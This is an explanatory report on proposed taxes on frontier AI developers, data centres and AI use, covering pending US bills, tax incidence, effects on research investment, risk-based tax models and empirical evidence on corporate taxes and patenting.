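# The innovation costs of taxing frontier AI development

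## Which taxes on AI developers have been proposed, and what would they fall on?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers, economists and some of these companies' own executives have proposed special taxes on the developers, the use of their models, or the data centres and electricity the models need. Most supporters want the revenue to go to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Opponents fear that the taxes would slow research or push it abroad. No published study appears to have measured how a tax on frontier AI development affects research, so both sides argue largely from other taxes and industries.

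The worry about revenue comes from the US government's reliance on payroll taxes. The Congressional Budget Office expects the government to collect $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If AI shifts income from wages to the owners of companies, payroll tax revenue falls. Existing taxes on AI developers would not make up the loss soon. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

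Bloomberg Government noted in May 2026 that nobody had yet introduced an AI tax bill in Congress. By the end of September, members had introduced five bills that would tax AI companies or data centres or withdraw their tax breaks, and in October a senior senator published a draft of another.

### How a frontier model is made and sold

AI development depends on specialised chips, which developers buy outright or rent from cloud providers. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. The chips sit in data centres, which need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) estimates that the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026.

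Researchers then decide what to build and run many small experiments before the company commits to a large training run. In that run, the chips pass huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers (the model's weights) and correct those numbers a little at a time until the network predicts well. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and one of the Senate bills sets its threshold at 10^25, or ten trillion trillion. The company pays for all of this before it has sold anything.

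Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Software first splits the request into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the model then produces its answer one token at a time, using some compute for each. Business customers usually pay per million tokens, while consumers pay a flat subscription or nothing. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough chips can run these "open-weight" models without paying the developer. Sales and new investment pay for the next round of chips, researchers and training.

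A tax on compute, tokens or revenue can miss most of what a tax on another of the three would cover. A training run uses a vast amount of compute but brings in no revenue. People on free plans and the developer's own researchers use tokens without paying for them.

### Who bears a tax, and what it costs in research

A tax base is what a tax is charged on, and the choice of base can matter more than the rate. For example, a developer with $10 billion of revenue and $12 billion of costs would owe $300 million under a 3% tax on revenue, but nothing under a tax on profit, whatever the rate, because it has no profit.

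The company that owes a tax may not be the one that bears it. A developer that owes a tax on tokens can raise its prices, accept a lower margin, bargain harder with its cloud provider, or hire fewer people. Economists call the division of the burden after prices and wages have adjusted the tax's incidence. It depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another, such as a price, changes by 1%. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is roughly the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand (ignoring the minus sign on demand). If a 1% higher price makes customers buy 1% less and suppliers offer 3% more, buyers bear three quarters of the tax. The formula is a rough guide here because only a handful of companies sell frontier models.

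The innovation cost of a tax is the research, inventions and spread of technology that the world loses because of it, wherever they would have happened. Moving research to another country is not in itself an innovation cost. Suppose a tax leads a developer to move 100 researchers from San Francisco to London, where they continue the same work. The United States loses 100 researchers, but the world loses little or nothing. If the developer cancels their project instead, the loss to the United States is the same, but the loss to the world is much larger. People who argue about AI taxes often cite national counts of researchers or data centres, which do not distinguish between these two cases.

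### The bills in Congress

The main American proposals attach at quite different points of the chain, from the construction of data centres to the ownership of the developer:

| Where it attaches | Proposal | Tax base | Rate | Threshold or exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | S. 5054 (Warner) | No new levy; ends a tax break on investment | None | Businesses that control AI data centres |
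| Electricity | H.R. 10102 (Salinas) | Electricity that data centres use | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Only sites above 1 megawatt |
| Compute | Wyden draft | Gross receipts of US data centre operators | Low single digits, in the August outline | Leaves out small local operators and small in-house IT |
| Model use | H.R. 10044 (Casar) | The larger of token value and AI revenue | 2% of tokens or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Leaves out some research and nonprofit uses |
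| Model use | Dario Amodei's suggestion | Revenue from model use | 3% | None stated |
| Model use | Gabriel Weinberg's offer | Token use | 10% | None stated |
| Ownership | S. 4825 (Sanders) | The company's shares | 50% | AI receipts above $200 million |

H.R. 10044 comes closest to a tax on AI models as such. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill on 6 August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and it went to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). PRIA, a bill-tracking service, summarizes the terms in *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Each year, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large model would pay the larger of two amounts: 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processed, or 3% of what it received for AI services, plus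 certain dealings with related companies. Those rates apply while U-4 unemployment, which also counts people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5%.

Under the "larger of" rule, a company owes 2% of the market value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue, whichever is larger. The token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times revenue, so a company that sells all its tokens at market price pays 3% of revenue. The token amount matters for a company that gives away much of its output or uses much of it in-house. With $10 billion of revenue and $20 billion worth of tokens processed, such a company would owe $400 million instead of $300 million.

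It is less certain whether in-house use counts at all. PRIA's summary describes a tax on tokens "processed", while the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the base as the value of the tokens that companies sell. If the base is tokens sold, the token branch would rarely apply to anyone. If it is tokens processed, the tax could reach those that a developer's own staff use, unless the research exclusion covers them. For open-weight models, Casar's office says that the company deploying the model pays, and only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration that funds jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

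Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed a "one-time, 50-percent tax" on stock rather than profits, as Thomson Reuters reported in *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Under the bill before the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), a company would pay in new shares instead of cash, issuing them to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of all its shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who owned 10% of it would then own 5%.

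The tax is only partly "one-time". Whenever the company issues shares after that, it must issue an equal number to the public fund. If it sold a tenth of the company to new investors, existing holders would have to give up a fifth. The same rule covers shares that staff receive as pay, even if the company granted the awards before the tax. Frontier developers depend on investors for money and pay researchers partly in shares, so this second part of the tax affects future research more directly than the first.

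The bill covers any company with more than $200 million of annual receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure (which includes chips), advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would therefore apply to chip makers and cloud companies, although *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (The Online Citizen, 2026), a company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business within 90 days, and the bill has rules against escaping the tax by moving the company's legal home abroad.

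Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States, under a plan outlined in an August paper by the committee's Democratic staff. A gross receipts tax normally needs a sale, and a company that trains models in its own data centre isn't selling anything by doing so. The biggest operators (those with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, in the paper's example) would therefore pay tax on either their actual receipts or an amount calculated by the tax authority, whichever is larger. The tax authority would calculate that amount by adding up part of the cost of buildings and equipment, the yearly bills for rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup. The same rule would apply to a data centre that sells more than half its services to one very large customer, for instance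 one that spends at least $2 billion a year on them.

If the markup were 10% and the tax 3%, a hypothetical data centre with $4 billion of yearly costs would owe $132 million, even if it only trained its owner's next model. For a frontier developer, Wyden's tax would therefore work much like a tax on compute, covering both training and inference. For all but the largest companies, the share of a data centre's assets that dates from before 2024 would be exempt.

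Wyden published draft legislation on 23 October 2026 that would impose the new tax and withdraw several existing tax breaks from data centres. The August paper had listed the deduction of an asset's full cost in its first year (bonus depreciation), benefits for investing in poor areas, and favourable treatment of property trusts. The Senate Finance Committee's October announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), adds research and development tax credits, which affect research more directly than anything in the August list. A narrower July bill, S. 5054, led by Mark Warner of Virginia, would end bonus depreciation for data centres and impose no new tax, as Leddy explained in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

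The simplest proposal is a tax on electricity. In August, Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced H.R. 10102, which would charge data centres of more than one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reported that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. A one-gigawatt site running around the clock would pay about $88 million a year. The tax would apply equally to data centres that train frontier models and those that store personal photographs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would put one fifth of the money into a federal trust fund that cleans up hazardous waste.

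A September bill from Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use as measured by the data that models generate, and the "excess profits" of AI firms, and would pay for worker programmes from an "AI Horizon Fund", according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor at the time.

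None of these bills has become law, and none appears to have moved since the midterm elections of November 2026. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) records no step after the bill's referral to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The post-election Senate fight over data centres was about land. Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reported on 19 November that Republicans had blocked a vote on Wyden's amendment to keep data centres off public lands. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Some states have already acted, including Virginia, which puts a surtax on the electricity data centres use.

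### Proposals from executives, candidates and Europe

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that the government take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it. Osmonbekov reported that Amodei called this a reasonable solution even though it went against his own economic interest. The revenue branch of Casar's bill uses the same rate. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said that his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. Weinberg is speaking as a customer of AI developers, and companies like his would also pay under Amodei's proposal if developers passed the tax on in their prices.

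Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California in 2026, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process, without naming the fraction. Even one thousandth of a cent per token would come to $10 per million tokens, a 200% tax on a model that sells at $5 per million. A fixed charge per token also becomes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper, while a tax set as a percentage of the price, as in the Casar bill, does not.

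Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office who now heads the American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can define a token well enough to tax it. He told Bloomberg Government that in a digital world things can be "multiplied, divided, rearranged" without limit. This is a strong objection to Steyer's version, because developers choose how their software splits text and could split it into fewer, larger pieces. The objection is weaker against a tax on what customers pay. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) take this approach in *Position*, defining token taxes as surcharges on inference at the point of sale, which leaves training untaxed. They argue that governments could enforce these taxes through existing ways of overseeing compute.

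Proposals outside the United States are less developed. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that AI should be taxed across Europe but admitted that he did not know how. European governments have the same reason to worry, since income tax supplies 52.4% of revenue in France. But about 170 countries have a value-added tax, which the United States lacks. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of AI taxes, would rather extend that tax to digital services it does not yet cover than create a new one. Businesses can usually reclaim the value-added tax they pay on purchases, so the extended tax would fall mainly on consumers and leave the use of AI in production largely untaxed.

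### Raising money or slowing AI

Most of the sponsors want to raise revenue. Wyden's staff write that their taxes "will not end data center development". Casar mainly wants to pay for jobs, though his office adds that the tax would cancel part of the tax advantage companies now get from automating a job. That second aim works only if companies buy less AI to automate jobs. The people who most openly want to slow AI tend to favour a tax on compute. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy institute that opposes a compute tax, describes advocates of the tax as wanting both to slow AI's rise and to protect the tax base.

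Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that one tax cannot do well at both slowing AI down and raising revenue, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. To illustrate the conflict, suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI before any tax, developers pass the whole tax on to them, and use then falls to (1 + t)^(−e) of its old level, where t is the tax rate and e is the elasticity of demand.

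| Tax rate | Elasticity of demand | Fall in use | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5 | 1.5% | $2.96 billion |
| 3% | 2 | 5.7% | $2.83 billion |
| 50% | 0.5 | 18% | $40.8 billion |
| 50% | 2 | 56% | $22.2 billion |

At either elasticity, raising the tax from 3% to 50% brings in more money and cuts use further, so a higher rate serves both aims over this range. The conflict between the aims comes from how customers respond. If they cut back readily, a 50% tax slows AI a great deal but collects little more than half of what it would if they hardly reacted. Nobody knows how strongly AI customers would respond to such rates. At the 2% or 3% in the Casar bill, their response would barely affect revenue, and the tax would not slow AI much in either case.

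The tax base also affects what the tax slows. Gordon and Patel observe that a tax on the compute used for training discourages the work that improves models. Its base also shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A token tax falls on everyone who uses a model, including businesses that use AI as an input, like steel or electricity, and the cost then spreads through the economy. For this reason, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Future tax policy*, would separate AI services that people consume from AI that firms use as productive capital. Economists have also made a case for taxing profits instead. Casar's answer, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, is that AI use would grow along with unemployment, while profits might have nothing to do with AI.

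Gordon and Patel add that a tax on true windfall profits would not reduce the investment behind them, but such profits are hard to identify and may be years away. Sanders's levy does not fit either aim neatly. The fund would pay out about 5% of its value a year, vote its half of the shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards. Those directors would have a duty to pursue public safety and worker welfare, even against the company's financial interest. They could slow or speed up a training programme regardless of the tax rate.

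## How can a tax reduce AI research, and when is that a loss?

A tax can make chips and electricity more expensive, reduce the profit from a successful model, take cash that would have funded the next one, or discourage customers from using AI. Each of these effects can reduce research, and which ones occur depends largely on the tax base. Whether the reduction is a loss to society depends on how much the research would have helped or harmed people outside the company.

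### How a tax leads a company to cancel research

A tax on compute or electricity makes research more expensive. If compute makes up half the cost of a research programme and suppliers pass on all of a 10% tax, the programme costs 5% more. The company may then run fewer experiments, but it may also look for ways to get more out of each chip, so its discoveries could fall by less than its use of compute.

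Taxes on revenue, profit or shares don't change the price of research, but they take part of the reward. For example, a company might expect $300 million of sales from a project that needs $100 million of research and $195 million to serve the customers, which leaves a gain of $5 million. (All amounts are present values, in which money due later counts for less.) If the company can't raise its prices, a 3% tax on revenue takes $9 million and turns the gain into a $4 million loss. A 21% tax on profit takes about $1 million, so the project is still worth doing.

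A company may also drop a good project because it cannot pay for it. If investors funded every worthwhile project, a tax on this year's cash would change who paid for research but not how much was done. But Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that investors find secret technology hard to value, and that a company may destroy the value of its technology by revealing the details. Large private investors, however, can do their own checks, and they have supplied most of the money that frontier developers have raised. A tax on revenue would force a loss-making developer to ask them for more.

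A tax on tokens affects research more slowly. It makes AI tools more expensive, so some customers use them less and the market for next year's model shrinks. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* predicts that small firms would suffer most, because large technology companies can absorb the cost. In arguing against a compute tax, ITIF lists drug development and epidemiology among the uses that would become more expensive. Both are research fields, so a tax on AI use could slow medical research even if AI companies trained the same models.

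### The user cost of research

Economists measure the effect of a profit tax on research by the user cost, the pre-tax value that a dollar of research must produce for the company to break even.

Let t be the tax rate on profit, and let A be the present value of the tax that the company saves on each dollar of research, through deductions and credits. The dollar then costs the company only 1 − A. If the research produces profit worth V, the company keeps (1 − t)V after tax. It breaks even when (1 − t)V = 1 − A, which gives

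V = (1 − A) / (1 − t).

A company that expenses its research deducts the full cost in the year it pays for it. At a tax rate of 21%, each dollar of research then saves 21 cents of tax, so A is 0.21 and the user cost is 0.79/0.79, or 1. A dollar of research has to produce a dollar to break even, just as it would with no tax. The government in effect pays 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the proceeds. The user cost is also 1 at a tax rate of 50%.

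| Tax rate on profit | When the company deducts research | A | User cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0 | 1.00 |
| 21% | At once | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 50% | At once | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 21% | One fifth now and one fifth in each of the next four years | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| 50% | One fifth now and one fifth in each of the next four years | 0.43 | 1.14 |
| 21% | At once, with a credit of 10 cents per dollar | 0.31 | 0.87 |
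| 21% | Never | 0 | 1.27 |

The rows with delayed deductions use a discount rate of 8% a year. A higher tax rate does not raise the user cost when deductions are immediate, but it makes a delay more costly. A credit can push the user cost below 1, which means the tax system subsidises research.

Taxes on compute and revenue raise the user cost even if the company can deduct them immediately. The 10% compute tax above raises it from 1 to 1.05. The 3% revenue tax raises it to about 1.09, because the company pays the tax on all of the project's sales, which are three times the research budget. A low tax rate on revenue can therefore discourage research more than a much higher rate on profit.

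The case for expensing applies poorly to frontier developers, because a company without profits has no tax bill to reduce. Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a cash-flow tax with full expensing would in theory fall only on economic rent, which is profit above what is needed to make an investment worthwhile. This requires the government to treat losses as generously as gains, which they consider difficult in practice.

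Suppose a project costs $100 million and has an even chance of returning $204 million or nothing. Before tax, the company expects to gain $2 million. If the government taxes profits at 21% and refunds 21% of losses, the expected gain is $1.58 million, so the project goes ahead. If it taxes profits but refunds nothing for losses, the company expects to lose $8.92 million. Google could deduct such a loss from its advertising profits. A company that only develops AI might wait years to use the deduction, or never use it.

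Korinek and Lockwood add that a high profit on a risky investment may be a reward for the risk rather than a rent. If a company runs ten projects that cost $100 million each, and nine fail while one brings in $1.1 billion, the whole programme makes a profit of $100 million. A 50% windfall tax on the successful project's $1 billion profit would take $500 million and leave the programme with a loss of $400 million, so a company that foresaw the tax would not start the programme.

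A tax can still affect where the research happens when the user cost is 1, because a company choosing between two countries for a very profitable project compares its total tax bill in each.

### Taxing inputs or final use

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax final consumption rather than the inputs firms use in production. Suppose a firm can do a task with $100 of compute or $105 of labour. It chooses compute, but a 10% tax on compute raises that cost to $110, so the firm switches to labour. The economy now uses $5 more of resources to produce the same thing, and the government collects nothing from the tax. A tax on the firm's final product would have raised money without changing how the firm made it.

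Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *The future of tax policy*. They treat a compute tax as a tax on capital that firms can build more of, so the tax leads firms to build less. They liken it to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. A token tax on a consumer's chatbot works like a sales tax and doesn't have that effect. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt AI used in manufacturing or research from token taxes, whereas the 3% tax that Anthropic's chief executive suggested would also cover sales to businesses. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the article.

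Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that a compute tax compounds along the supply chain, as a tariff on car parts does. This is true if the government also taxes the tokens that the compute produces, or if each firm adds a percentage markup to its costs. But if the government taxes compute once and each firm passes on only the extra cost, the tax does not grow along the way.

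The case against taxing inputs has two limits that matter for the United States. Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital becomes worthwhile when a government cannot tax consumption heavily enough, and the United States has no federal value-added tax. They also consider taxes only as a way to raise revenue and leave out any harm that AI development does to others, so their analysis does not count against a tax meant to reduce that harm.

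They would change their advice for a distant future in which AI systems own most capital and spend the proceeds on their own goals. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then miss most of the economy. In a simple model of that world, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

### The argument over taxing capital

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel want to tax capital for a different reason. Today machines need people to run them, so as owners accumulate machines, each new one adds less, returns fall and wages rise. Trammell and Patel expect this pattern to end once AI and robots can do all work. Extra machines would then stay useful without extra workers, and nearly all income would go to the machines' owners. The rich save more than others and can invest in private AI companies closed to ordinary savers,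 so their share would keep growing. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, could stop this.

They accept that the tax would do serious economic harm. In an automated economy, growth would come from building more machines, so a fall in saving would lower growth permanently. Capital would also move faster to countries with lower taxes. If investors earn 5% a year and put all new investment in the country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade. If they earn 100% a year, this takes one year.

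Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, replied that the tax would fall on workers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he starts with savers who insist on a certain return after tax, for instance 4%. If the government takes 20% of the return, an investment has to earn 5% before tax. Nobody makes the investments that would have earned between 4% and 5%. Workers have fewer machines to work with and their wages fall, while savers still get their 4%. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but savers could still respond by saving less. The easier it is for machines to replace workers, the more the stock of capital shrinks.

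Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income will reach zero. For that to happen, capital would have to keep growing without limit, unless machines can replace people perfectly at everything. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year as better chips appear. If savers want a 3% return on top of that, new hardware must earn at least 33% a year forever, however much already exists.

The two sides are mostly describing different periods. While wages are a large part of income, a capital tax can lower them in the way Albrecht describes. If labour earned almost nothing, there would be little wage income for the tax to reduce, and the harm would be slower growth, as Trammell and Patel expect. Albrecht's result also depends on savers supplying any amount of capital at a fixed return, an assumption he calls reasonable but not a deep truth. Both sides expect a capital tax to reduce investment,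 and this applies to AI research because training runs are investments.

*Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) offers a reason to accept some loss of investment. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, and Weinzierl suspects they do so partly to make the economic system seem legitimate. If AI made a few owners extremely rich, this benefit could outweigh that loss.

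### What others gain from the research

A small tax leads a company to cancel the projects it was only just willing to do. Those projects are worth about as much to the company as they cost, so it loses very little by dropping them. Most of the loss or gain from cancelling them goes to everyone else.

Suppose a project costs $100 million, is worth $101 million to the developer, and would give other people $40 million of benefits they don't pay for. If the project does no harm, the world loses $41 million when a tax stops it. If the project would also have imposed $60 million of uncompensated harm on other people, the world is $19 million better off without it.

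Economists call the unpaid benefits spillovers. Those who have measured them across industries usually find that society gains considerably more from research than the company that pays for it does. In AI, rivals learn from published methods and hire each other's researchers, and anyone can build on an open-weight model.

Albrecht describes two further kinds of spillover. Producers learn by doing, so today's chip and model makers may lower costs for later producers. AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and its developers earn nothing from many of the inventions that others base on it. On this reasoning, the right compute tax could be negative, meaning a subsidy. Albrecht is cautious about the argument because Nvidia may keep most of what it learns from making chips, leaving little spillover, and because people can invoke unmeasured spillovers or harms to justify almost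 any policy.

Some of a developer's revenue also comes from rivals, with no gain to the world. A company that spends $1 billion to train a model slightly better than its rival's may earn the money back by taking the rival's customers, who benefit only from the small improvement. If a tax stopped this kind of spending, the world would lose less than the company would lose in revenue.

ITIF focuses on productivity. It cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that US productivity will grow by 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s, and expects AI to help close the gap. It does not estimate how much a tax would reduce AI's contribution. It also predicts that a compute tax would send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. If so, the tax would hurt the United States but do only slight harm to innovation overall.

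ITIF also disputes the need for the revenue. In its model, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue dropped below the previous year's. For the tax base to keep weakening over a decade, the share would have to fall to roughly 21%. This is an argument against rushing to tax AI for revenue, but it doesn't address AI harms whose costs developers don't pay.

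### When slower progress can be worth it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove dangerous. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster happens after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology at that point cannot switch back. The damage in those sectors grows with the technology's power and is one to five times their output.

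Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that a new technology is safe, so it should be adopted gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption should take longer in the second case because a faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because delaying it now sacrifices relatively little of its benefit, so much of which lies far in the future.

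Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this. Per unit of output, it should equal

(chance of danger × yearly disaster rate × chance of being stuck × damage to others) / (discount rate − growth rate of the new technology).

Suppose a disaster in one sector would cause damage worth three times the sector's output, and companies would bear two thirds of that damage. With the slower-growing technology in the example, the tax starts at (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1)/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 36% of output. With the faster-growing one, the denominator falls to 0.002 and the tax starts at 250% of output. Both figures are far above the 2% or 3% in the Casar bill, but the formula is a poor guide to any actual rate because a modest change in one growth rate multiplies the tax by seven.

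The model also describes the use of the technology, not its invention, and assumes that the technology improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it. In practice, revenue from customers helps pay for research, so slow adoption would also slow research, a loss the model leaves out. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely people use the technology. If some dangers appear only in use, society learns less by waiting than the model assumes. Their results therefore support caution in deploying AI in sectors where mistakes are hard to reverse much more strongly than they support a tax on training runs.

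Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to keep using AI. At a 2% risk, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption, and it is best not to start using AI. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

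As people become richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so at some point they should stop using AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them. If doubling their income always adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If wellbeing has a ceiling, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

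In the second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, when people adopt AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. A higher number in the first column means that extra money loses its value faster as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
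| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth barely changes the answer in the lower two rows, because people there are already close to the ceiling, but longer lives change it a great deal. A lower death rate can offset a risk of extinction because both affect people's chance of staying alive. A tax that delayed cures could therefore be a serious loss even to people who care little about becoming richer.

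Neither of Jones's models shows that a small tax would help. In the simpler one, each unit of progress adds risk, so reaching the same point more slowly carries the same total risk. A delay is useful if people use the time to make AI safer, but Jones leaves this out, and competing companies might not use the time that way.

### Taxes aimed at particular harms

If some AI activities cause harm that developers don't pay for and others bring benefits that developers aren't paid for, a single tax rate will be too high for some activities and too low for others. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue for matching each tax to a harm. Their three reasons for taxing AI are to make companies pay for harm they cause, to compensate those who bear the costs, and to fund oversight.

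Electricity is the clearest example of a cost that data centres impose on others. Utilities expand the grid in anticipation of demand from data centres, and households may share the bill if the demand does not appear. A tax on electricity use would encourage efficient chips and training methods. A tax on the capacity that a data centre reserves would address the problem more directly by encouraging it to forecast its needs accurately. Ohio already has a similar rule, though not a tax, that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. If such a charge equals the cost that the data centre imposes on others, it stops only research that is worth less than its full cost.

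Harm from dangerous capabilities is much harder to price because it can't be metered. A tax on compute would apply the same rate to a model that predicts the weather as to one that helps attackers break into computers. Faivre and Cen admit that the cost of a harm is often difficult to estimate, but reply that a government can set the rate below its best estimate and still collect money for oversight. This is a reasonable answer if the tax is meant to pay inspectors, but it is less convincing if the tax is meant to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer that expects large profits can pay the tax and proceed.

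Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) identify another difficulty in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*: developers disagree about how risky their systems are, and a regulator can't observe what each believes. The same tax might deter a cautious developer whose system is safe but fail to stop an overconfident one. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system needs a limited trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. A developer that might have to withdraw a finished system would expect a smaller reward for building it, so this policy also discourages innovation, but most strongly for systems that seem likely to fail the trial.

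## What happened to research when other innovative firms were taxed?

Economists have good evidence on how taxes on profit affect research, because American states and German towns have changed their tax rates thousands of times. The evidence on taxes on sales is thinner and comes mainly from one industry, medical devices. Economists have no comparable episode to study for a tax on computing power.

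### Inventions lost and inventions moved

Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021), in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, assembled records of everyone who had patented an invention in the United States since 1920 and matched them to state and federal tax rates. For the years 1940 to 2000, they compared each state's patents before and after a tax change with those of other states, adjusting for differences in income, population density and research tax credits.

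The study measures a tax by the share of profit that a company keeps. At the average combined tax rate in its data, 46%, a company kept 54 cents of each dollar of profit, and raising the rate by one percentage point reduced that share by 1.9%. A state's patents fell by 1.3% to 2.8% for every 1% fall in the share, so one more point of corporate tax reduced a state's patents by roughly 2% to 5%.

The lower figure comes from comparing changes over ten-year periods and is probably safer. States that cut taxes may adopt other business-friendly policies at the same time, and this method does more to separate the effects of the two. As a further check, Akcigit and colleagues used only federal tax changes, which affected states differently, partly because some states let companies deduct federal tax from their taxable income. They found a larger effect, 3.5%. They also studied the biggest state reforms,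 which moved the corporate rate by about four percentage points on average. Three to four years after a rise of that size, a state had 12% to 15% fewer patents than similar states without a reform.

One state's loss may be another's gain, so the study also followed individual inventors. Among inventors who worked for companies, a 1% fall in the share of profit kept after tax reduced each inventor's patents by 0.49% and the number of such inventors living in the state by 1.25%. On these figures, a little over a quarter of the state's loss was invention that never happened, and the rest had moved elsewhere.

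Akcigit and colleagues go further and conclude that almost all of the effect of corporate taxes on a state came from relocation. But their calculation includes self-employed inventors, who seem to patent slightly more when corporate taxes rise, though that estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Frontier AI researchers work for companies, so "about a quarter lost" is the better summary for them.

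Akcigit and colleagues also compared total US patents with federal tax rates, and found a much smaller effect of corporate taxes than in their comparison of states. A company can avoid a Californian tax by moving to Texas, but it would still owe a federal one. For a federal tax on AI profits, an elasticity of 0.49 is therefore a more sensible starting point than 2.8. At today's federal rate of 21%, one more point of tax lowers the share of profit a company keeps by 1.3%, which would mean about 0.6% fewer patents, though the data are consistent with a drop of anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%.

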